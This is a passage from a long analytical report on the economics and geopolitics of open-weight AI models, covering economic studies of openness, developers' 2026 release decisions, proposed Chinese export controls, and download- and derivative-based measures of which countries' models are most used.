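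The paper then estimates how adoption affects the developer's next model. Having 100 more downstream developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality of the next generation. This estimate is statistically weak and comes from only 62 pairs of successive models.

The last step assumes that each company chose the degree of openness that was best for it. At that level, the cost of being slightly more open must equal what the company earns now from more users plus the future value of a better next model. Jamison and Yu find that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs. If the companies chose sensibly, the future value must make up the rest.

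Alibaba, which owns Qwen, was the only one of four owners with a clearly positive short-term benefit, which fits a company that sells cloud services. The estimates for Meta and Mistral were close to zero. DeepSeek's was so uncertain that it could have been larger than Alibaba's.

The figure of less than half is fragile. Nobody outside these companies observes the cost of openness, so Jamison and Yu infer it from the companies' choices. To do so, they set the short-term benefit per user at 2.5, but when they use the resulting costs to estimate that same benefit, they get 0.03. A natural remedy would be to repeat the steps until the two numbers agreed, but they report that this was unstable with their data. A company that released models for some other reason, such as hiring or government pressure, could also appear in this analysis to be investing in its next model.

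The study can't explain why some companies release no weights. Every model in it has downloadable weights, so it compares more open releases with less open ones. The paper lists the absence of closed competitors such as Claude as a limitation.

### When customers get used to one model

A developer can also publish only part of what it has, and choose how much to charge for its own service. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study these choices together in a theory with two periods. In the first, a developer sells a model to one business customer, which adapts it to build an app. In the second, a rival offers an equally good model for a low fee, and the customer may switch.

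The customer earns θ for each unit of use and pays the developer a fee w. Use is proportional to the app's quality, Q. Building an app of quality Q costs the customer cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant and η is the model's openness, so a more open model is cheaper to adapt. The customer's profit is highest when Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/(2c). More openness and a lower fee both lead to a better app and more use.

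Two effects carry over into the second period. The customer's staff have learned how this developer's models behave, which makes it cheaper to keep using them. Xu and colleagues write this saving as 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of the learning. But the developer's published material also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt, by a factor of 1 + η. Both developers now charge the same low fee, so the customer stays if kQ is at least as large as η, meaning that its experience is worth at least as much as the help the published material gives the rival.

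The developer therefore has three sensible strategies. Xu and colleagues call them Harvest, Defend and Dominate. With the values they use for one of their illustrations (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5), the formulas give these results:

| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | First openness | First-period use | Customer's second supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
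| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | The rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | The same developer |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | The same developer |

When learning is weak, the developer can't keep the customer at a reasonable cost, so it opens everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. When learning is stronger, the customer becomes worth keeping, and the developer publishes much less to keep them. When learning is stronger still, a low fee encourages so much use that the customer is attached to the model by the time the rival arrives, so the developer can be open again.

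This leads to what Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. Suppose learning is strong, at 0.26, and a law requires full openness. The rival's model is now so easy to adapt that the developer will lose the customer whatever it does. The developer no longer has a reason to keep its fee low, so it raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while second-period use rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. The law therefore reduces the combined benefit to the companies and their users.

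In this illustration, the trap appears only in a narrow range of k, from just above about 0.257 to 0.267, the highest value the theory covers. When k is 0.25, the same law makes people better off overall. Xu and colleagues also show that the trap can disappear when the customer's experience carries over to other models.

The theory also leaves out the cost that matters most to DeepSeek, which is the revenue it loses when rival hosts run its model. In the theory, no rival host can run the developer's model, so the developer collects a fee on all use, however open the model is. This describes a company that publishes good documentation and tools better than one that puts its weights on Hugging Face under the MIT License. The theory assumes that the two models are equally capable, so it doesn't cover a leader whose model is better.

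### When the law rewards openness

Regulation can also give companies a reason to open their models. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) ask when such an exemption would change a developer's decision about openness. They model a game between a developer with a general model, a specialist firm that can improve it for one field, and a regulator that sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for any model below it.

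The two firms first bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses an openness level between 0 and 1, and after that the specialist decides how much to improve the model. Openness lowers the specialist's cost of improving the model but leaves the specialist to pay for running it. As the developer makes the model more open, it gives up more of its share of the revenue and gets a reputational reward instead. It also pays more to document the release and less to run the model for others.

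Without any regulation, developers of strong models keep them closed in this game, while developers of weak ones often open them partly, to get the specialist's help. Qiu and colleagues compare this with Google's habit of releasing smaller open models alongside stronger closed ones. With regulation, the developer opens its model only if the penalty is larger than

t(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

where t is the minimum openness, δ is the developer's share of the revenue, α₀ and α₁ are the model's quality before and after the specialist's work, ε is the reputational reward and c is the cost of running the model. A stricter minimum or a more profitable closed model requires a larger penalty.

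If the penalty is too small, the developer pays it and stays closed, and both firms are worse off. If it is large enough, the developer opens the model. Both firms can then gain if the model is weak, because the specialist improves it so much, but if it is strong, openness mainly moves money from the developer to the specialist. If the minimum and the penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out competing developers and safety risks. Without competitors, a developer in their game can't release a model to push down a rival's prices.

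### What distrust of the provider's country changes

None of these four studies includes the provider's country as a factor. In Xu and colleagues' study, the customer compares only fees and adaptation costs. In Qiu and colleagues' study, the specialist takes any profitable model. Habibi groups developers by size and by whether they seek a profit, and all three of the large companies are American. Jamison and Yu give each owner its own constant, which absorbs all of the company's lasting traits. If some users avoided DeepSeek and Qwen because they are Chinese, those constants would include the effect without separating it from the other traits.

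In the illustrative example, the follower would earn 90 from a closed model. If foreign buyers refused to send it their data, it would earn only 50. Releasing the weights would bring in 65 (20 plus a gain of 45 from release), so it would release them. Distrust makes openness more attractive here because the company has less to lose. This works only if buyers who refuse the service will accept the weights. If they also distrust the model itself, the gain from release shrinks, and below 30 the company does better to stay closed.

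The same arithmetic applies to American developers. If foreign buyers stopped trusting American servers and the leader's closed earnings fell from 100 to 80, it would still keep its model closed, because releasing it would bring in only 77. If closed earnings fell to 70, it would release the model and earn 73. The leader would therefore switch to release only if distrust cut its closed earnings by more than a quarter.

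In Xu and colleagues' theory, a customer's distrust of a rival developer's country would have much the same effect as stronger learning. The customer would be reluctant to switch to the rival's model, so its current developer could publish more without losing the customer. If the customer distrusted the current developer's country instead, that developer would have to publish less or accept losing the customer.

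A government can also change a developer's decision by paying it to release its model. In the example, a payment of 30 would raise the tipping point from 75 to 125, and even the leader would release. Artzi thinks industrial policy is probably behind the rise of China's open-model developers, but calls this a deduction and says outsiders may never know how much those companies depend on state subsidies.

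## Are developers still releasing their best models?

As of December 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish the weights of their best models. Alibaba did so for part of the year and then stopped. Meta publishes the weights of its second-best model, while OpenAI and Google give away smaller models than the ones they sell. None of these policies looks permanent, because Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese search company Baidu have all changed theirs at least once since the start of 2025.

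| Developer | Models with published weights | Models kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters (preview April 2026, final August) | None known |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion (July 2026); Kimi K3.1 Pro (autumn 2026) | None since its first Kimi model |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, 744 billion (June 2026); GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GLM-5-Turbo (spring 2026) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8, in versions of 27 billion and 2.4 trillion (2026) | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max and the newest flagship (November 2026) |
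| Meta | Llama (2023 to 2025); Muse Glimmer (August 2026); Muse Spark Open, 816 billion (October 2026) | Muse Wonder |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, 952 billion (July 2026) | None known |
| Nvidia | Nemotron series | None known |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) | All its GPT flagships since GPT-3 |
| Google | Gemma series | Gemini series |

### What American and European developers release

It is unclear whether Meta still releases its best models, because news reports contradict each other. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026) without publishing the weights. On 10 August it released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse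 Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. A day later, Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) reported that Muse Spark would remain closed.

Meta released Muse Spark Open for download on 15 October, and the model can handle up to a million tokens at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. It is an adapted copy of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. By then Meta also had a stronger family of models, Muse Wonder, which it sells only through its paid interface, as Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported. The flagship that Meta had promised to open in August was therefore its second-best model when it became available to download.

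Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from an American company. In Meta's own tests, it scored 76.4 on a programming benchmark, against 85 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but did better than K3 at choosing and using tools. It is also much easier to run than K3. Two Apple desktop computers with the maximum memory can hold it, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026).

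Thinking Machines, an American startup, published Inkling on 14 July. The model accepts text, images and audio, and Hugging Face (2026) recorded it as the largest open-weight release of the preceding month.

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, but it never considered releasing the weights of its flagship. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the gpt-oss release in July to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews new models on a personal blog, wondered whether OpenAI also wanted time to beat the latest Chinese releases.

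Google takes the same approach with Gemma, its small open-weight models, which it offers alongside the closed Gemini. Nvidia can afford to publish its Nemotron models because it earns its money from chips. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3, its flagship at the time, in December 2025. Anthropic has never published a model's weights.

### Did Chinese developers close their models because they needed money?

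Many Chinese companies released more open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring review that Baidu published no models on the platform in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each published eight to nine times as many as before. By April 2026, some of these companies seemed to be moving back toward closed releases. Baidu kept its ERNIE 5.0 closed, and Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own cloud. Z.ai, which had built its reputation on open models, did the same with GLM-5-Turbo.

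ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from that month, attributed the move to closed models to Chinese developers' lack of money for training. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, against about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese state had spent hundreds of billions on chip hardware but had barely begun to fund AI developers. ChinaTalk expected companies to keep releasing open models mainly to get attention, and mostly models that weren't quite China's best. It argued that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 would not change other developers' finances.

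In *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, Thorbecke argued the same month that Alibaba did not yet represent the rest of the country. Openness had spread Chinese models through the economy and weakened the advantage American companies were spending to gain. In Thorbecke's view, giving up openness could harm China more than keeping it.

Releases over the summer mostly supported Thorbecke's view. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT License, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. On 27 July, Moonshot published downloadable weights for Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model, open or closed. Alibaba released a Qwen 3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Both companies that ChinaTalk had used as examples of closing had therefore later released large models.

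ChinaTalk was right about the need for revenue, though, as Moonshot's terms show. K3 was available only on Moonshot's own platform for its first 11 days, and the weights then came out under a custom licence. A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it sells access to K3 that lets customers set their own inputs or train the model further, and if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million a year. This does not cover products with K3 built into a particular feature, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

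Webster and Xu write in *Kimi's Tightrope* that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds that threshold, and they expect Moonshot to get a share of the platforms' revenue. A company that uses K3 internally pays nothing. This arrangement recovers some of the sales that Moonshot would otherwise lose to rival hosts. It also creates a risk, because American officials could prohibit a contract with Moonshot more easily than a free download.

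Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, but it attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. K3 then brought in more customers than Moonshot could serve, and the company had to pause new sign-ups. When Moonshot can't serve all the demand itself, it loses few sales by letting other companies host the model.

Chinese developers have also raised more money than ChinaTalk's account suggests. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than $7 billion and Moonshot about $2 billion, according to Blaze Media's opinion piece *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). These sums are small next to the tens of billions that leading American developers spend. Moonshot is also preparing to go public, which will probably increase the pressure on it to show revenue. In Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still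 pay*, an analyst at Counterpoint Research describes an open model as a strong way to win users but an incomplete business. The analyst adds that selling shares can pay for the next round of training but can't create lasting revenue. Chinese developers charge so little that their losses can grow as they gain users.

But a stock listing doesn't force a company to close its models. MiniMax was already trading in Hong Kong when it made an open release in October.

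Alibaba changed course again in the autumn, launching its newest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's November article, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. ChinaTalk's explanation fits this case well, because Alibaba has a large cloud business on which to sell a closed model. But by November, cyber risk and the government's proposed export controls were also possible explanations, and we can't tell from Alibaba's decision alone which of them mattered.

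### The largest Chinese and American releases

In August 2026 Hugging Face compared the largest open models from each country month by month. The largest Chinese release was bigger than any American one in almost every month of the year, according to baeke.info's summary of the analysis, *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026). An article carried by CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, described a widening gap in both scale and licensing.

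Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) went further and reported that the Chinese models were the largest and most capable. But size is a poor measure of capability. GLM-5.2 has less than half as many parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro but scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 also uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, so it is about 3.4 times the size of Muse Spark Open but does only about 2.5 times as much computation per token.

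Monthly comparisons also depend on which dates they cover. Inkling was the largest release of the four weeks to 14 July, but K3 came out 13 days later and was nearly three times as large. The Chinese lead holds despite these objections, because Chinese models also outperform other open-weight models in the tests in the previous sections. However, parameter count does not measure quality directly, so the size gap does not mean that K3 is three times as good.

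American developers have narrowed the gap a little since August. Before Muse Spark Open, Meta's only open-weight release of the year was the much smaller Glimmer. But Muse Spark Open is about half the size of V4-Pro, and it scored below a Chinese model that was already three months old on Meta's own programming test.

### Safety as a reason to hold back

In autumn 2026 several Chinese companies weakened their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing them. Tencent removed some functions from its Hy4 model, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai had earlier reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that autumn that the cyber skills of AI models "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". Ding and Anderson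 cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, so a determined attacker may be able to restore some of what the developer removed as a precaution. Withholding the weights prevents this but also protects sales, so it is hard for outsiders to judge a company's motives when it cites safety. Z.ai's motives are easier to judge because it did the safety work and then gave the model away.

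Some releases are simply late. In August, Fortune reported that Z.ai was thought to be close to releasing a larger GLM-5.3, which many expected to rival the best American models in cyber skills. By late November, Z.ai had reportedly pushed back its release calendar. Tom's Hardware attributed the delay to a shortage of advanced chips after the United States tightened its rules on renting them in Asia. When a Chinese company hasn't released an expected model, it may have been unable to finish it on time.

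### What Beijing wants

On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Some observers instead took the speech as a decision to support open-weight releases whatever the risk. Webster points out that the next of Xi's four principles was about risk and control, and that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government AI plan, written before modern language models existed.

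China benefits considerably from open models, which put Chinese technology into foreign companies' products, may bring customers to Chinese cloud providers, and undercut American developers' prices while Washington restricts China's access to chips. According to ChinaTalk, the state's encouragement has not come with much money, and in April it said it would be very surprised if the state had agreed to spend the billions needed to subsidise open models. This is some evidence that state subsidy is not the main reason Chinese developers release open models.

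Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will close the models once it fears that dissidents might use them. Chinese internet users have to verify their identity at several points, the released models have some political censorship trained into them, and running the strongest ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. Officials could have stopped K3's release, so they evidently did not consider its risk too high. In early July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) had reported that analysts thought a change in regulation might be close.

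The change came on 16 October, when the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of export-controlled technologies. For large models, a company would need a licence to export the weights or private know-how, such as the source code and methods of training. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model falls under the rule if it meets any one of these tests:

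- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest were at about a fifth of it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 met this test.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures, including overall performance, amount of use and training efficiency. The draft doesn't name the ranking, and different rankings often disagree.

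The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule that covers only models trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. That condition could exclude many models. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, still treated the scope as unsettled on 20 November, five days after the deadline for comments.

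Under any reading, the proposal treats open release gently. The ministry's published answers, which appear in full in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), distinguish several ways of taking a covered model abroad:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
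| Publishes new weights as open source | Automatic licence, more or less on filing |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |

A Chinese company would therefore find it easier to release a model's weights publicly than to install the model privately for a foreign bank. Keeping the weights in China and selling access is simplest, because it needs no licence. This slightly encourages companies that are undecided about openness, as Alibaba seems to be, to close their models. DeepSeek's December policy of approving online access and downloads separately makes a similar distinction, though DeepSeek may have other reasons for it.

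A ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* presents the exemption for public technology as support for open development. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives companies a reason to rush out their largest models before the rule becomes final. Companies could also design models to stay just below 2 trillion parameters.

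Some of the other proposed controls could affect general models indirectly. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes and disguises malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, and would require licences for technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. A general model that is very good at programming may be able to do both. It is unclear whether the ministry would apply these controls to such a model, so a cautious company might remove the skills. That is probably one reason for the changes to Hy4 and K3.1 Pro.

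So far the controls have not stopped releases. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and they must judge for themselves whether a release counts. Six days later a social media outlet of the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Those releases were an easy test of the controls because neither company had a model above 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out after the registration rule took effect, was a harder test. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called it the largest open-source model in the world, which makes it at least as big as K3. The article, in the Communist Party's main newspaper, praised the release of the kind of model that the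 draft would control.

### American calls for domestic open models

China's lead in open-weight models has also made them a political cause in the United States. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warned in September that the US strategy of focusing on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In an essay accompanying Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, presented Meta's open models as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, and urged the US government to support American efforts.

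The largest public appeal is an open letter that Microsoft published, dated 24 July, three days before Moonshot released K3's weights. Most of its signatures came over the following days. It had 25 signatories at first and 50 a day later, when OpenAI and Google joined. Amazon was missing from the early list but had signed by August, while Anthropic had not.

The companies ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also want lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, which they defend as a standard technique, from unlawful attempts to copy closed models. They never mention China in the text, although it appeared while Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese models.

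The letter does not commit its signatories to releasing anything. OpenAI and Google signed it and kept selling their best models without releasing the weights. Among the large signatories, Meta did the most to follow through, with two releases in the next three months, but it had its own commercial reasons and withheld Muse Wonder. The letter is good evidence that hundreds of companies want open-weight models to exist, but much weaker evidence that any of them will fund the next one.

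### Forecasts

In *What comes next with open models*, written for Interconnects in the spring of 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected a lasting division of the market. Closed models would stay ahead and do the most demanding office and programming work. Large open-weight models would trail them but be good enough for many uses. Small open models would do narrow, repetitive jobs, often delegated by a closed model. Lambert thinks companies have neglected these small models, which can be 10 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the best closed ones on such tasks. A company might, for example, train one small model with a separate add-on for each of its internal tasks.

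Lambert expected the gap between closed and open models to grow. Closed developers increasingly train models in complex simulated workplaces, which are easier to hide from competitors than written answers. The next gains are likely to come in fields such as law and health care, where much of the necessary material isn't on the public web. A closed developer can also design the model, its tools and the user interface together, while an open model has to work with other developers' software. Apart from Nvidia, few companies have a strong financial reason to publish a frontier model, so Lambert expected fewer of them to keep competing.

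Parts of this forecast have held up well. Meta and Alibaba now each offer a closed flagship, a large open-weight model and smaller ones. Kimi K3 briefly came close to the leading American models, but the gap in points had widened again by November. The number of large open developers has not yet fallen as expected, because Thinking Machines and Meta joined them after Lambert wrote, and none of the main Chinese ones has left entirely.

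Lambert also thought a shift towards paying for finished products, such as programming assistants, could favour openness, because the weights would matter less and companies would give up less by publishing them. Moonshot and Z.ai already sell popular programming subscriptions for models that anyone can download. The rush of sign-ups for K3 also suggests that customers will pay for the product, though those who signed up before 27 July had no other way to use the model.

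Later forecasts focus more on governments. Webster thinks models' growing cyber skills could lead Beijing to restrict releases. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek and Z.ai to exceed 2 trillion parameters, which would bring most leading Chinese developers under the export rule. In Ding and Anderson's article, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5 argues that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber skills as strategic assets as they approach American levels.

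If these forecasts are right, Chinese developers will have the strongest reasons to stop publishing their best models when those models catch up, because customers would pay more for closed access and the government would have more to protect. A persistent gap would make continued openness more likely. Alibaba may provide an early test. In September it announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the proposed limit, and it has not kept to one policy on weights for a whole year.

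## Whose open-weight models are used most?

Chinese open-weight models lead American ones on every global measure of use. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most of the downloads, and DeepSeek leads among large models. These measures are rough, though. Through most of 2025, people who could choose freely between open-weight and closed models usually chose closed ones.

### Four ways to count

Nobody can directly count how often people use an open-weight model, because companies that run one on their own machines don't report that use to anyone. Researchers rely on four indirect measures instead.

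| Measure | What it counts | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files on Hugging Face | Automated requests inflate it; one download can serve millions of users |
| Derivatives | Adapted models that people publish | Companies usually keep their adapted models private |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Text processed through one online marketplace for models | Leaves out self-hosting and direct sales by OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
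| Research papers | Papers whose authors used a model | Says little about business use, and runs months behind |

Downloads are the most common measure of use, but also the easiest to misread, because Hugging Face counts one whenever a program requests a model's files. Software that fetches the same model every day adds to the count each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automated tests keep fetching an old 125-million-parameter model that hardly anyone uses.

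This is one reason small models dominate downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year figures, attributes 83% of all-time downloads to models with fewer than 1 billion parameters and 1% to models with more than 100 billion. One small model, which search software uses to compare sentences, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months.

Download counts understate the use of large models, because a cloud company can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro once, store a copy and sell access to thousands of customers. The largest models probably account for far more than 1% of use.

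### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding search models and image generators, and assigns each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, the Chinese total had been 97 million and the American total 177 million.

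Qwen had 942 million of those downloads, more than four-fifths of the Chinese total. Most of its advantage comes from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had about as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes adoption of models from newer developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai as close to negligible, even though these models are among the strongest.

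Derivatives are better evidence that a person chose the model, because making one takes work. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its maker has named the base model. Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Qwen models alone were the base for 69% in February 2026, so nearly all of China's lead on this measure comes from one company. The European share fell from 58% to 4% over roughly the same period, as developers moved on from Mistral's early models.

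Hugging Face's August 2026 report shows Qwen still well ahead. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), Qwen models had about 2.05 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported 3 billion as a six-month total, but CCPIT says this is Alibaba's cumulative count across all platforms, including the Chinese site ModelScope.

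The August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, also counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google models. Qwen gained about 200 derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year, including in weeks without a new release. This steady growth suggests that many developers now start from Qwen by habit.

Estimates of China's share of downloads vary widely. Longpre and colleagues put it at 17.1% for models released between August 2024 and August 2025, just above the American share of 15.8%. They had access to Hugging Face's internal logs, counted each user at most once a day, and included every kind of model. Hugging Face put the Chinese share at 41% in spring 2026, and Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found it was over 45% among recently uploaded models.

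Most of the difference probably comes from repackaging. Volunteers convert popular models into smaller files that run on ordinary computers, and Longpre and colleagues credit those downloads to the volunteers. One such account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of all downloads in their data, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. About 58% of downloads were credited to individuals or online groups with no clear country. Without those, China's share rises to about 40% and the American share to about 37%.

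Download totals are also hard to compare. Praas and colleagues count more than 500 million downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, while Lambert and Brand count 476 million for the whole Llama family since late 2023. China leads under both methods, but a download figure means little without knowing how it was counted.

These totals also don't show where the downloaders are. Hugging Face found that models are typically used most in the region where they were developed, so some of Qwen's lead must come from users in China. Downloads in China don't show whether people in other countries trust Chinese models.

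### Do American models do better for their size?

A model with 1.5 billion parameters will usually collect many more downloads than one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model with others of similar size at the same age. They call the result the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads model m has received t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the number the tenth-ranked model in its size class, b, had received at the same age. A score of 1 means the model has just reached the top ten for its size. Lambert and Brand use the tenth-ranked model because a single very popular model would distort an average.

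DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days. The tenth-ranked model of its size had about 1.1 million at that age, so V3.2 scored 0.59. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B had 21.5 million after 180 days, 20 times the target for its class.

| Model | Country | Size class (parameters) | RAM at 30 days | RAM at 60 days | RAM at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | US | 100–250 billion | 13.1 | 13.7 | 21.7 |
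| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 100–250 billion | 14.9 | 11.0 | – |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | China | 100–250 billion | 7.3 | 6.7 | – |
| MiniMax M2.1 | China | 100–250 billion | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5 | China | Over 250 billion | 20.2 | 9.1 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | Over 250 billion | 6.4 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | China | Over 250 billion | 10.1 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| GLM 4.7 | China | Over 250 billion | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
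| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | Over 250 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Lambert and Brand point out that the two American models reached 17 to 20 times their target within two weeks of release, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 stayed below theirs. They take this as a sign that American models are relatively popular. Someone worried about Chinese models might go further and conclude that buyers avoid them when a good American one is available.

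The rest of the table makes that hard to believe as a general rule. Z.ai, a Chinese company, made both GLM 4.7, which scored 0.7 after 30 days, and GLM-5, which scored 20.2. Kimi K2.5 and the large Qwen 3.5 also did well, although they are Chinese, like DeepSeek V3.2.

The comparison also mixes two size classes. The table has no recent American model above 250 billion parameters, so we can't tell how one would have done against DeepSeek V3.2. Competition was weaker in the smaller class, where gpt-oss 120B had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026 and the runner-up had 6.1 million.

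A fairer test compares the three models with about 120 billion parameters. At 60 days, gpt-oss scored 13.7, Nemotron 11.0 and Qwen 6.7. The American models scored 1.6 to 2 times as high as Qwen, as we would expect if some users preferred an American model. But gpt-oss also had OpenAI's name on it, and Alibaba released several Qwen 3.5 models around the same time, which may have split the interest among them. Three models are too few to separate these explanations.

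RAM can also change a good deal after the first few months. Lambert and Brand list DeepSeek V3.2 as the fourth most downloaded model of its size on 23 May 2026, with 16 million downloads less than 180 days after its release. Either most of those downloads came after the third month, or this count and the one behind the early RAM score cover different versions of the model. Either way, the low early score is poor evidence that people rejected it.

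### What researchers use

Scientific papers give some idea of who uses a model, which download counts don't. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million papers for the names of language models. Software then checked that each name referred to a model (and not, for example, to the constellation Gemini) and that the model had been used in the research, not just mentioned. A further step removed statements about using AI to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

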